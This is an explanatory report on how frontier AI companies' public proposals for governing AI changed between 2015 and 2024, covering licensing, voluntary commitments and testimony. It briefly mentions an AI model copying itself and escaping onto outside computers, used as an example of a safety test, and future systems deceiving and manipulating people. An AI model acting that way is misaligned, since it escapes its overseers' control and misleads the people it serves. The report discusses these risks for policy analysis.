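# How frontier AI companies' public governance proposals have changed, 2015 to 2026

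## The companies, the kinds of rule and six questions for comparing proposals

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Since 2015 they have published proposals for how governments should govern AI, in charters, newspaper articles, testimony, consultation papers and draft laws. The earliest statements relied mostly on self-restraint. In 2023 some companies asked for government licences. By 2025 companies commonly asked for transparency rules and a federal law that would override state laws. The 2026 proposals included binding tests and limits on the pace of progress.

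Nearly all of these proposals could be reported under the headline that an AI company wants regulation, including some that would leave the company with fewer legal duties than it has now. To tell them apart, readers need to know something about who the companies are, what kinds of rule exist, and how much force a given document has.

### The companies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the for-profit has been a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's board and held 26% of its equity when the restructuring closed. In June 2026 the company filed confidential paperwork for a stock-market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential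 SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, but in 2025 it released two smaller open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation, has taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, and does not release the weights of its Claude models.

Google DeepMind grew out of a London laboratory that opened in 2010 and that Google bought in 2014. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns it outright, so its formal policy filings often carry Google's name. DeepMind's main Gemini models are closed, and a smaller family, Gemma, is open-weight.

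Microsoft develops its own models and sells other companies' models through its cloud business. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave Microsoft a 27% stake in OpenAI, worth around $135 billion, and access to its technology through 2032 (Fortune, 2025). A rule on OpenAI's models therefore affects Microsoft both as a part owner of OpenAI and as a seller of its models.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, published the weights of its main models, the Llama series, between 2023 and 2025, which gave it a particular stake in how legislators write safety duties. The policy analyst Dean Ball points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers of open-weight models often cannot monitor use, and that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. A law requiring developers to monitor use or keep safeguards in place would therefore come close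 to banning open-weight models, even though closed developers could comply as a matter of routine.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). xAI became SpaceXAI in July and SpaceXSI in October. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked the second change to President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence". The company has released the weights of some older Grok models.

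### The kinds of rule

Policies can restrict an activity or enable it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction at the start of its method for scoring AI bills. Company proposals often combine the two, offering a duty the company would accept and asking for a protection it would like.

The least binding kind of rule is the voluntary commitment, a promise with no legal penalty of its own. Its most developed form is the safety framework, a company's policy stating which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk.

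A transparency law requires companies to publish safety policies and test results and to report incidents, but it doesn't require them to get approval for a model. A regulator can fine a company for failing to publish or for publishing something false, but the law doesn't let it stop a release because the published results look bad.

Audits add an outside party who checks whether the company did what it said. Their value depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. One version is the self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds and a government oversees, such as FINRA for US brokers. Ball proposes a similar system in which competing private bodies, authorised by government, would certify developers who opt in. In return, developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Competing certifiers have an incentive to be lenient, and Ball includes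 safeguards against their lowering standards to attract developers.

Pre-release testing means evaluating a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. In the United States, a government body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does these evaluations. Licensing goes further by barring companies from training or releasing certain models without a government permit. If the government does nothing, a company that has tested its model can release it under a plain testing rule but must keep waiting under licensing.

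Ball opposes a central regulator of either sort. He thinks it would be slow and underfunded, and would give every threatened profession, from lawyers to doctors, a single place to lobby for limits on AI. As evidence that it would be underfunded, he cites the Commerce Department bureau that enforces chip export controls, which lacked adequate funding and modern computer systems despite support from both parties.

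Liability rules determine who pays after harm has happened. They need no regulator. Companies may ask for more liability or, more often, for a shield against it. A related idea is to regulate the uses of AI but not its development. Ball sees a role for use-based rules but finds them insufficient. In Ball's example, AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, and the police would have to pursue each case while the model's developer might owe nothing.

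A federal law preempts state laws when it overrides them on the same subject. Congress could preempt differing state rules by replacing them with a single stricter rule, or by blocking them without setting any rule in their place.

Export controls restrict the sale of technology abroad. The most important ones for AI began in October 2022 and cover advanced chips and the equipment for making them. They reduce chip makers' sales and hold back foreign competitors, so a US company that only trains models gives up little by supporting them. An international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would inspect or limit AI development across borders. Governments would first have to agree on its powers, so this request is the least likely to bind anyone soon.

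### What gives a rule its force

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It binds companies directly, courts enforce it, and only another statute or a court ruling can remove it. Congress usually leaves the detail to federal agencies, which write binding rules under the statute. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the normal procedure, in which the agency publishes a draft, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final rule. States also pass statutes, which is why preemption matters so much to companies that sell in all fifty states.

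An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It can bind private companies only through powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report on very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. An order alone generally cannot override state law, so a company that wants preemption needs Congress.

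A company can rewrite its own pledge whenever it likes, although the Federal Trade Commission can in principle treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and investors can sue over misleading statements. A promise to a state official is harder to drop. OpenAI's restructuring needed the assent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* lists a veto for the nonprofit over new model releases among the resulting commitments. Both attorneys general's offices have an interest in that veto, although no legislature voted on it.

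### Where companies state their positions

Companies speak about regulation in many places, and the same statement can have no consequences for the company in one place and serious consequences in another. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a brief on "costly signals", which are statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it later backs down. The brief distinguishes four mechanisms. A sender can tie its hands with a public commitment, incur an unrecoverable cost at the outset, accept costs that fall due in instalments, or take on an upfront cost that it can later recover. Most corporate policy statements use the first mechanism at best, and they bind the company only loosely.

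Charters and op-eds are fully public and carry little risk. They tend to state principles, years before any bill exists or without naming one. Testimony to a legislature is riskier because members can ask follow-up questions, the record is permanent, and knowingly false statements to Congress are a crime. Even so, a witness can endorse a licensing agency in general without seeing a draft bill to create one.

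Consultation responses are longer and more specific, and in the United States most are public. They are also written for several audiences. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) observes that regulators, competitors, customers and investors all read them. It gives Anthropic as an example of a company that publicly stresses catastrophic risk while presenting its own safety framework as a model for others. A response can therefore serve a commercial purpose even if the regulator ignores it, though the stated concern may still be sincere.

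It is unclear how much these responses influence regulators. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI dockets, the public files on proposed rules and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the others, and those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that industry overwhelms agencies with technical material, at least through public comments. But Tran and colleagues also cite earlier research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

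A letter on a named bill is the most informative public document a company produces. It refers to a fixed text, legislators can act on it within days, and allies on the losing side remember it. The quarterly lobbying disclosures required by US law are also public, but they show a company's spending and the bills it lobbied on, not which side it took. Trade associations reveal even less about their members' positions. An association can oppose a bill in its own name while a member praises the bill's aims in an op-ed, and outsiders rarely learn how the members voted.

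Safety frameworks are different because following one requires a company to keep committing staff and computing power, and perhaps to delay a launch. In CSET's terms, these are instalment costs. The company can also remove these requirements by amending the framework, so the framework's value as evidence depends on how it has been revised.

### Six questions

Political scientists have a tool called "institutional grammar" for breaking written rules into components. *Institutional AI* (2026), which applies it to AI agents, traces it to Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom and lists five components: who the statement governs; whether they must, may or must not act; what the action is; under what conditions the statement applies; and what happens if they fail to comply. Adding the last component, the "or else", turns a norm into a rule.

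In this grammar, a statement needs only an actor, an action and a context, according to *IG Parser* (2025), a guide to software for coding such statements. The word "must" and the sanction are optional, so a company pledge with neither is still a complete statement. The *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) treats the sanction as a second statement nested inside the first. Someone has to impose the sanction under some condition, so if a proposal mentions "penalties" without naming who imposes them, the second statement is incomplete.

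Adapted to AI proposals, with one addition for the American federal system, the grammar gives six questions.

1. Who is covered? The answer may be a class of models or a class of companies. Ball prefers companies, because developers now update models almost weekly and "the model" is becoming hard to pin down.
2. What triggers the rule? It may be a public release, a dangerous test result, or a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies.
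3. What must the company do? Publishing a document, passing a test and halting a training run are very different burdens.
4. Who decides whether the company has done it? Candidates include the company, an auditor, an agency and a court.
5. What happens on failure?
6. Which other laws does the rule displace?

The second question is easy to underrate because a fixed compute threshold can soon become outdated. Ball puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. If that means a fivefold gain, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training today would take 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two, so a threshold fixed at 10<sup>26</sup> would soon miss it. The same law could also cover ever smaller firms as the frontier advances, which is Ball's own concern, because those firms may be unable to comply.

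Suppose, then, that a company publishes this invented proposal:

> Developers of frontier models should test them for dangerous capabilities before release.
> A single national standard should govern this testing.

Either column below would be a fair way to turn it into law.

| Question | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers that sign up | Every company above a set level of spending on AI training |
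| What triggers the rule? | Release of a model that the company itself classes as frontier | Any new model above a threshold that an agency revises yearly, including models for internal use |
| What must be done? | Run tests of the company's choice and publish a summary | Give the agency 60 days of access and fix the serious problems it finds |
| Who decides? | The company | The agency, with appeal to a court |
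| What happens on failure? | The company explains itself in its next report | The agency blocks the release and can fine the company |
| Which laws are displaced? | All state laws on AI | Only state laws that require the same tests |

The strong version is effectively a licensing system. The weak version is a statute that leaves companies' commitments effectively voluntary, and because of its last row, it could leave companies less regulated than before if any state already had a stricter law. Most real proposals combine answers from both columns, and one weak answer can undo several strong ones. For example, a power to block releases has little effect if the threshold is set above every existing model, or if the company decides whether it has passed.

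A proposal can also be strong without being good. These questions favour rules that bind, and Carvão and colleagues concede that no method of comparing policies is free of value judgements. The strong version above would hold back a dangerous model for 60 days, but unless its drafters defined "new model" carefully, it would also delay security fixes.

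## From self-regulation to licensing, 2015 to 2023

### Altman's blog posts and the founding of OpenAI

In early 2015 Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), a post on his personal blog, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked the US government and all other governments to regulate its development. He thought this would require a new agency, because the technology industry no longer trusted the US government.

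The agency would begin by monitoring companies, which would regularly show regulators what their systems could do, though not how they had built them. Past some checkpoint, the law might require developers to work only on computers cut off from any network, to let outsiders review parts of the code, and to have a person approve each round of changes in self-improving software. Altman doubted that these safeguards would stop anything except accidents. He worried less about foreign rivals, since he did not think "a little bit of regulation" would cancel the lead that US companies had.

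Altman admitted that the plan was not nearly specific enough. He gave no number for the checkpoint and no penalty for ignoring it. But he was asking for binding law, and he did not yet have an AI company that would be subject to it. Another technology executive, Elon Musk, had already suggested regulatory oversight of AI in a talk at MIT in October 2014, and the headline of Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) treated Altman as a latecomer.

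Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario". This was Dario Amodei, who later led research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. The two men had therefore discussed regulation eight years before they asked the Senate for licences and mandatory tests in 2023, so it is hard to argue that they thought of it only once they had a market position to protect.

In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a "Manhattan Project for AI". He reasoned that humanity probably could not be stopped from building AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes this passage in its account of OpenAI's origins. According to the copy of the email that Musk later filed in court, Altman added that the project would obviously comply with and aggressively support all regulation.

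The public announcement in December included none of that. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, whose researchers would publish their work and share any patents. It asked governments for nothing, and the organisation itself was to be the safeguard, with no shareholders to satisfy and a commitment to spread the technology widely. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release the same day, including OpenAI's wish for AI to be distributed as evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

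### Promises the companies made to themselves

By 2018 OpenAI had become less sure about publishing everything. In its Charter, a page of principles about artificial general intelligence (AGI) released that April, OpenAI said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

In the best-known part, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to AGI before it did. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

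The reasoning behind the clause is sound. Two laboratories in a close race each have a reason to skip tests, and if one withdraws, the other can slow down. But the commitment has large gaps. OpenAI would decide whether the rival was close enough and safety-conscious enough, and a laboratory in a race has a strong incentive to judge its rival's safety work inadequate. The clause does nothing if OpenAI is ahead. An agreement between rivals to stop competing might also raise antitrust problems. No outsider could enforce the promise, and the Charter does not ask any government to impose it on anyone else.

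Google published its AI Principles two months later, on 7 June 2018, following a dispute with its staff over Project Maven, a contract to analyse military drone footage. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* reported that day that more than 4,000 employees had signed a letter against the project. Google listed seven objectives, including avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and said it would not pursue four kinds of application: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

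The weapons pledge was clear enough that outsiders could have noticed a breach. The first exclusion was much looser, since Google could go ahead with a harmful technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The principles applied only to Google, which called them "concrete standards" but named no outside body to check them. Google dropped the weapons and surveillance pledges in 2025, and OpenAI's 2026 principles omit the promise to assist a rival, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

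### Requests to governments before ChatGPT

Microsoft made the most specific request of these years, and it covered only facial recognition. In July 2018 its president, Brad Smith, published a blog post asking Congress to regulate the technology, and in December he set out what a law should contain. Vendors would have to explain in plain language what their systems could and couldn't do, and let independent testers check them for accuracy and bias. Businesses would have to put up notices where they used the technology. A person would have to review any result before it led to a decision with serious consequences. Police would need a court order to track a named individual in public, except in an emergency.

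Smith also explained why a company would want such a law. If Microsoft turned down sales on principle and its competitors did not, the competitors would get the business. A law would hold them all to the same minimum standard. OpenAI's Charter reflected the same worry that a careful company loses to a careless one, but OpenAI had promised to stop competing, while Smith proposed binding the competitors. His argument doesn't depend on goodwill, because a company that has already accepted a restriction gives up nothing more when it becomes law, and gains when its rivals must accept it too.

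Google took a different view in *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, a white paper from early 2019. The paper held that self-regulation and co-regulation (rules that industry and government develop together) had mostly worked and would continue to suffice "in the vast majority of instances". It also listed five areas in which governments should give more guidance: safety, how to assess fairness, how far companies must explain an AI system's decisions, when a human should take part in a decision, and who is liable for harm.

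Most of the suggested actions are guidance, such as collecting examples of good explanations, but a few would have had legal consequences. Google thought governments should decide in which contexts a machine must not make the final decision alone. It proposed safety certification marks, which companies would mostly award to themselves after a self-assessment, as manufacturers do with Europe's CE mark. Existing regulators could ask for the paperwork and make their own checks if they had concerns. Google also asked governments to consider liability caps and safe harbours in fields where the fear of being sued might discourage useful products. Safe harbours protect companies from lawsuits if they meet set conditions. These were the clearest legal changes in the paper, and they would have reduced companies' exposure. Google also warned that delay could produce a "global patchwork" of rules that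 would slow AI development. US companies later used "patchwork" to describe state laws.

A year later, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, sounded more eager for regulation. He wrote in the *Financial Times* of 20 January 2020 that he had no doubt AI needed regulation, and that it was too important not to regulate. His specific proposals were closer to the white paper. He said that existing rules, such as the EU's data protection law, could serve as a foundation, that regulators of medical devices already had good frameworks to start from, and that self-driving cars would need new rules. He asked for a proportionate balance between potential harms and social opportunities, and for governments to align their rules internationally. He named no new duty for Google. A later set of recommendations from Google begins with much the same advice, to take a sector-by-sector approach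 that builds on existing regulation.

Of the companies' statements from 2018 to 2020, only Microsoft's was specific enough for legislators to turn into a bill without much guessing, and it covered a narrow product. No company asked for a law on the training or release of powerful general models in these years, although OpenAI was already planning around such models.

### Altman asks for a licence

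OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Within days, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, signed by Musk, asking laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 16 May 2023, Altman appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.

Late in the hearing Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman's answer, in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, had three parts:

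1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and could take the licence away.
2. The government would set safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model must pass before anyone deploys it. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
3. Independent experts, and not only the company or the agency, would audit whether a model met those standards.

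This is full licensing. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether a company would have an incentive to behave if an agency could put it out of business, and Altman agreed that an agency should have that power. He also said that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Christina Montgomery of IBM, sitting beside Altman, told Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency, and argued for rules on particular uses of AI.

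Two details make the request weaker than it first looks. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what sort of licensing he had in mind, Altman said it was not for "what these models are capable of today" but for systems on the way to AGI, so GPT-4 would have needed no licence. Altman (2023) had also asked the government, in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, to consider a combination of "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capability. Registration only obliges a developer to tell the government what it is doing. The written version, which OpenAI's staff presumably had time to weigh, therefore allowed a much lighter rule than the one Altman described aloud.

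Altman also risked little by proposing the agency when he did. Fortune (2023) reported that day that there was "no immediate sign" that Congress would write sweeping AI rules. No bill to create the agency was close to passing. In Europe, where legislators were far along with an actual law, OpenAI had been lobbying for lighter treatment of general-purpose systems. The testimony is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would accept, though none of this shows that Altman was insincere, especially given what he had written in 2015.

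### An international authority, and a line below it

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, extended the idea internationally. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* dealt with AI systems dramatically more capable than AGI. It proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely and under what security developers deployed them. The three men thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this enforceable.

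They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many of the current ones, or everyone could agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit how fast capability at the frontier grows each year. Altman had made a similar suggestion in a February essay on OpenAI's plans for AGI, writing that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit growth in the computing power used for new models. OpenAI's public proposals therefore already included a limit on pace by May 2023, but they didn't specify a number, a date or who would enforce it. The idea drew much less attention than the comparison with nuclear inspections.

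In the post, OpenAI also argued that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It considered the risks of current models comparable to those of other internet technologies. Quartz pointed out that OpenAI had not made clear which models would fall below the threshold, or how the threshold related to the licences Altman had just described to Congress. The journalist Kevin Drum quoted the exemption in full on his blog, Jabberwocking. He thought superintelligence was the better part of 20 years away, and concluded that OpenAI was offering to regulate only superintelligence and wanted everything that already existed left alone.

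Drum's timetable looks much too long today. His complaint about the threshold has held up better, because a threshold above every existing model does not restrict its proposer on the day of the proposal. But a proposer who sincerely considered current models fairly safe and future ones unsafe would choose the same threshold. The test would be whether the proposer kept asking for the rule as its models approached the threshold.

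### Microsoft's blueprint and Google's objection

On 25 May Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which went into more detail on licensing than OpenAI had. It divides AI into three layers: applications, such as a tool that screens loan requests; the highly capable general models beneath them; and the data centres that run the models. Microsoft thought existing laws and regulators could provide most of the oversight for applications, but it wanted a new agency to license the models and data centres. A developer would notify the government before a very large training run, assess the risks, and have experts inside and outside the company test the model before release. It could then deploy the model only in a licensed data centre, whose operator would have to know who its customers were, as banks must.

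Microsoft also wanted to require "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as electricity grids, so that a person could always slow the AI down or switch it off. This requirement would have applied whether or not the AI was at the frontier.

The data-centre licence was Microsoft's own addition. It made sense for enforcement because data centres are large and few, and harder to hide than a copy of a model. It would also have suited Microsoft, which already ran some of the world's biggest data centres and employed many people to deal with regulators. Smith still supported licensing in September, when he returned to the same Senate subcommittee. The hearing record, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), includes his prepared statement and his later answers to senators' written questions.

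Google disagreed with both companies. Three days after Altman's testimony, it issued a white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, introduced it in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress* (2023) with a variant of Pichai's line, that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well". He dismissed calls for a halt as unlikely to succeed and likely to harm the countries that heeded them.

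In the paper, Google asked more of companies than it had in 2019. It wanted the law to require documentation, a risk assessment by independent experts and disclosure of the results for "high-risk AI systems", with penalties for those who did not comply. However, the experts could be "internal or external", so a company could use its own staff. Google defined high-risk systems by their purpose, as those "intended for use" in applications that could significantly harm people or property, or cut off access to essential services. It also asked for some legal relief, including an exemption from competition law so that companies could work together on safety research.

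In June, Google rejected the new agency in its response to the Commerce Department's request for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. It preferred a "hub-and-spoke approach" to a "Department of AI", Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) reported. The hub would be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that develops technical standards, and the spokes would be the regulators that already oversee finance, health care and other industries. Google argued that AI raises different problems in a bank and in a hospital, and that a single new agency would write rules too far removed from either. It cautiously supported audits and certification and, according to Search Engine Journal, stressed how many aspects of a system an auditor would have to evaluate.

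NIST publishes standards that companies may follow or ignore. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* called NIST's lack of enforcement authority the main problem with putting it in charge. Google's plan would therefore depend on sectoral regulators, each working from statutes that Congress had written for other products. Google's Walker told the *Washington Post* that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models, though he thought NIST was well placed to lead.

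People at Google also stressed different dangers. On 30 May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined Altman, Amodei and hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Google's filings that spring, by contrast, were mostly about discrimination, consumer safety and economic opportunity.

### OpenAI and Google on the six questions

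The column for OpenAI combines Altman's testimony with the superintelligence post, and the column for Google combines the white paper with the June filing.

| Question | OpenAI, May 2023 | Google, May and June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Any development effort above a threshold | Those who build or deploy systems for high-risk uses |
| What triggers the rule? | A level of capability or computing power, with no number given | An intended use that could seriously harm people or property, or block essential services |
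| What must be done? | Obtain a licence, pass tests for dangerous capabilities, undergo independent audits | Document the system, have experts assess its risks, disclose the results |
| Who decides? | A new US agency with outside auditors, and later an international authority | Existing sector regulators, advised by NIST |
| What happens on failure? | The agency withdraws the licence; the international authority restricts deployment | "Proportionate penalties", after a chance to fix the problem |
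| Which laws are displaced? | None named | None named |

OpenAI's answers in rows three to five are stronger, but its high threshold would have delayed their effect. Google proposed lighter duties, which could have started at once because banks and hospitals were already using AI.

The two plans would also have missed different dangers. Suppose a company releases a general chatbot that can walk a novice through making a pathogen. Because nobody intended that use, the release itself would trigger no duty under Google's definition. Under OpenAI's plan, the chatbot would have to pass a test before release if it was powerful enough to need a licence. Now suppose a hospital buys a small, badly designed system that sends sick patients home. Google's plan would cover the system, but OpenAI's would not, however many people it harmed. A country could have adopted both plans, and Microsoft's blueprint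 came close to suggesting that. As the last row shows, neither company was yet asking Congress to override state laws, and the states had passed hardly any on frontier models.

### Amodei's testimony and Meta's case for open release

On 25 July, Amodei testified before the same subcommittee that had heard Altman, and he based his case on the danger that AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic had spent six months studying this risk with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making such a weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or easy to find by searching. Models at the time could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei said that if progress continued at the same rate, models might fill in all of them in two to three years, and many more people could then carry out a large attack. He wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

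He asked for three things. The United States should secure the supply chain through chip export controls and better protection against model theft. New and more powerful models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and by national security experts in government. Congress should also fund NIST and others to work on measurement, because nobody yet knew how to test models well.

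The second proposal would bar a company from releasing a model that failed testing, so it comes close to licensing, even though Amodei put less weight on a new agency than Altman had. The third is in some tension with the second, because if the science of testing is in its infancy, a mandatory test may pass a dangerous model or block a safe one. Amodei in effect proposed developing the tests and the legal requirement at the same time, since the danger might arrive before the science was finished.

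Meta, by contrast, released Llama 2 as an open-weight model on 18 July 2023. It was free to use, but firms with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open release speeds up innovation because more developers can build on the technology, and improves safety because more people can find and fix flaws. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current models fell far short of the hype about them. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later accused the companies asking for licences of trying to shut out competitors in the name of safety.

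The comparison with open-source software is partly right, because outside researchers can study an open-weight model in ways that a closed company rarely permits. But flaws in a model are harder to fix after release. When researchers find a flaw in a program, the maintainers issue a fix and most users install it. When they find that a model can help with an attack, the developer cannot recall the copies already downloaded, and an attacker has no reason to install a safer version. This matters more for more dangerous models. The danger from Llama 2 was probably small, which is why Meta and Anthropic could disagree so completely while both making reasonable claims about the models of 2023.

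### A joint paper and eight voluntary commitments

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published on 6 July 2023, made the most developed argument for licensing. Markus Anderljung wrote it with more than twenty co-authors, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers. Their employers did not adopt the paper as company policy. It gives the reasons for licensing that were mostly missing from the testimony.

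Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They saw three difficulties in regulating such models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what its model can do. Developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after deployment. And a model's abilities can spread quickly through theft, open release or imitation. These difficulties suggest that a regulator who waits for harm will act too late, so oversight has to begin during development.

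"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three building blocks. Experts would set safety standards, developers would register with and report to regulators so that governments could anticipate new developments, and some mechanism would make developers comply. For this mechanism, the paper discussed voluntary certification, then a regulator with powers to enforce the standards, and then licences, which could apply to releasing a model or to training it. The paper did not insist on licences, and it warned that badly designed rules could slow innovation or let large firms capture the regulator. But it firmly maintained that self-regulation would not be enough. Employees of three leading companies co-wrote the paper, which argued more carefully than anything those companies had published and made the drawbacks of licensing easier to see.

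What governments obtained that month was voluntary. On 21 July the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There were eight:

1. Test models internally and externally for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security, including biological and cyber risks.
2. Share information about risks and dangerous capabilities with other companies and with governments.
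3. Protect "proprietary and unreleased" model weights against hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders for finding and reporting flaws.
5. Develop ways, such as watermarks, for people to tell whether audio or images come from AI.
6. Publish reports on models' capabilities, limits and appropriate uses.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

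The third of the eight commitments covers only weights that a company intends to keep private, so Meta could sign it three days after releasing the weights of Llama 2. The commitments that concern particular models apply only to models more powerful than the best already released, and the text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the released models. OpenAI had proposed the same threshold for licensing. The commitments do not require a company to withhold a model that fails a test, and no official could stop a release. The eighth commitment describes what the companies already intended to do.

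The companies agreed to follow the voluntary commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The first, second and sixth commitments later became standard contents of transparency laws. Outsiders could also check the companies' conduct against the list, and Google published its own progress in *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September.

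For the rest of 2023 the companies put more work into their own policies than into the proposed licensing agency. Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. In September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks, which promised to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, Amodei described such policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework in December.

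The same summit brought Google DeepMind's concerns closer to those of its rivals. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) cited research suggesting that future systems could plausibly carry out cyberattacks, deceive and manipulate people, or help develop weapons, risks that Google's American filings had treated only lightly. In another voluntary agreement, Google DeepMind and the other leading developers, including the newly founded xAI, accepted in principle that governments could help test their models before release.

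Google's head office was by then turning its attention to spreading the benefits of AI. On 14 November, two weeks after President Biden's executive order on AI, Walker (2023) introduced a paper on how governments could help more people benefit from the technology. In his introduction, *An opportunity agenda for AI*, he observed that governments were busy with governance frameworks and said it was "time to widen the aperture".

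## Narrower requests: transparency rules and federal preemption, 2024 to spring 2026

### Altman on democratic and authoritarian AI

On 25 July 2024 Altman published an op-ed in the *Washington Post* about who would control AI. Fourteen months earlier he had asked the Senate for an agency that could license powerful models, but licensing was not among the four steps he proposed in the op-ed.

Altman described a choice between a future in which the United States and its allies spread AI's benefits and one in which authoritarian governments use AI to keep and expand their power, and wrote that there was "no third option". Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*, lists the four steps Altman proposed for a US-led coalition: improve its security to keep its lead, build far more data centres and power plants, adopt a "commercial diplomacy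 policy" on export controls and foreign investment, and find new ways to set international norms. For the last, Altman pointed to ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses. He mentioned his earlier idea of an IAEA for AI as just one possibility.

Governments would have done most of the work in this plan. OpenAI would have had to tighten its own security, but otherwise the plan offered AI companies infrastructure, diplomatic help and some protection from foreign rivals. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", and that every emerging technology sector does the same.

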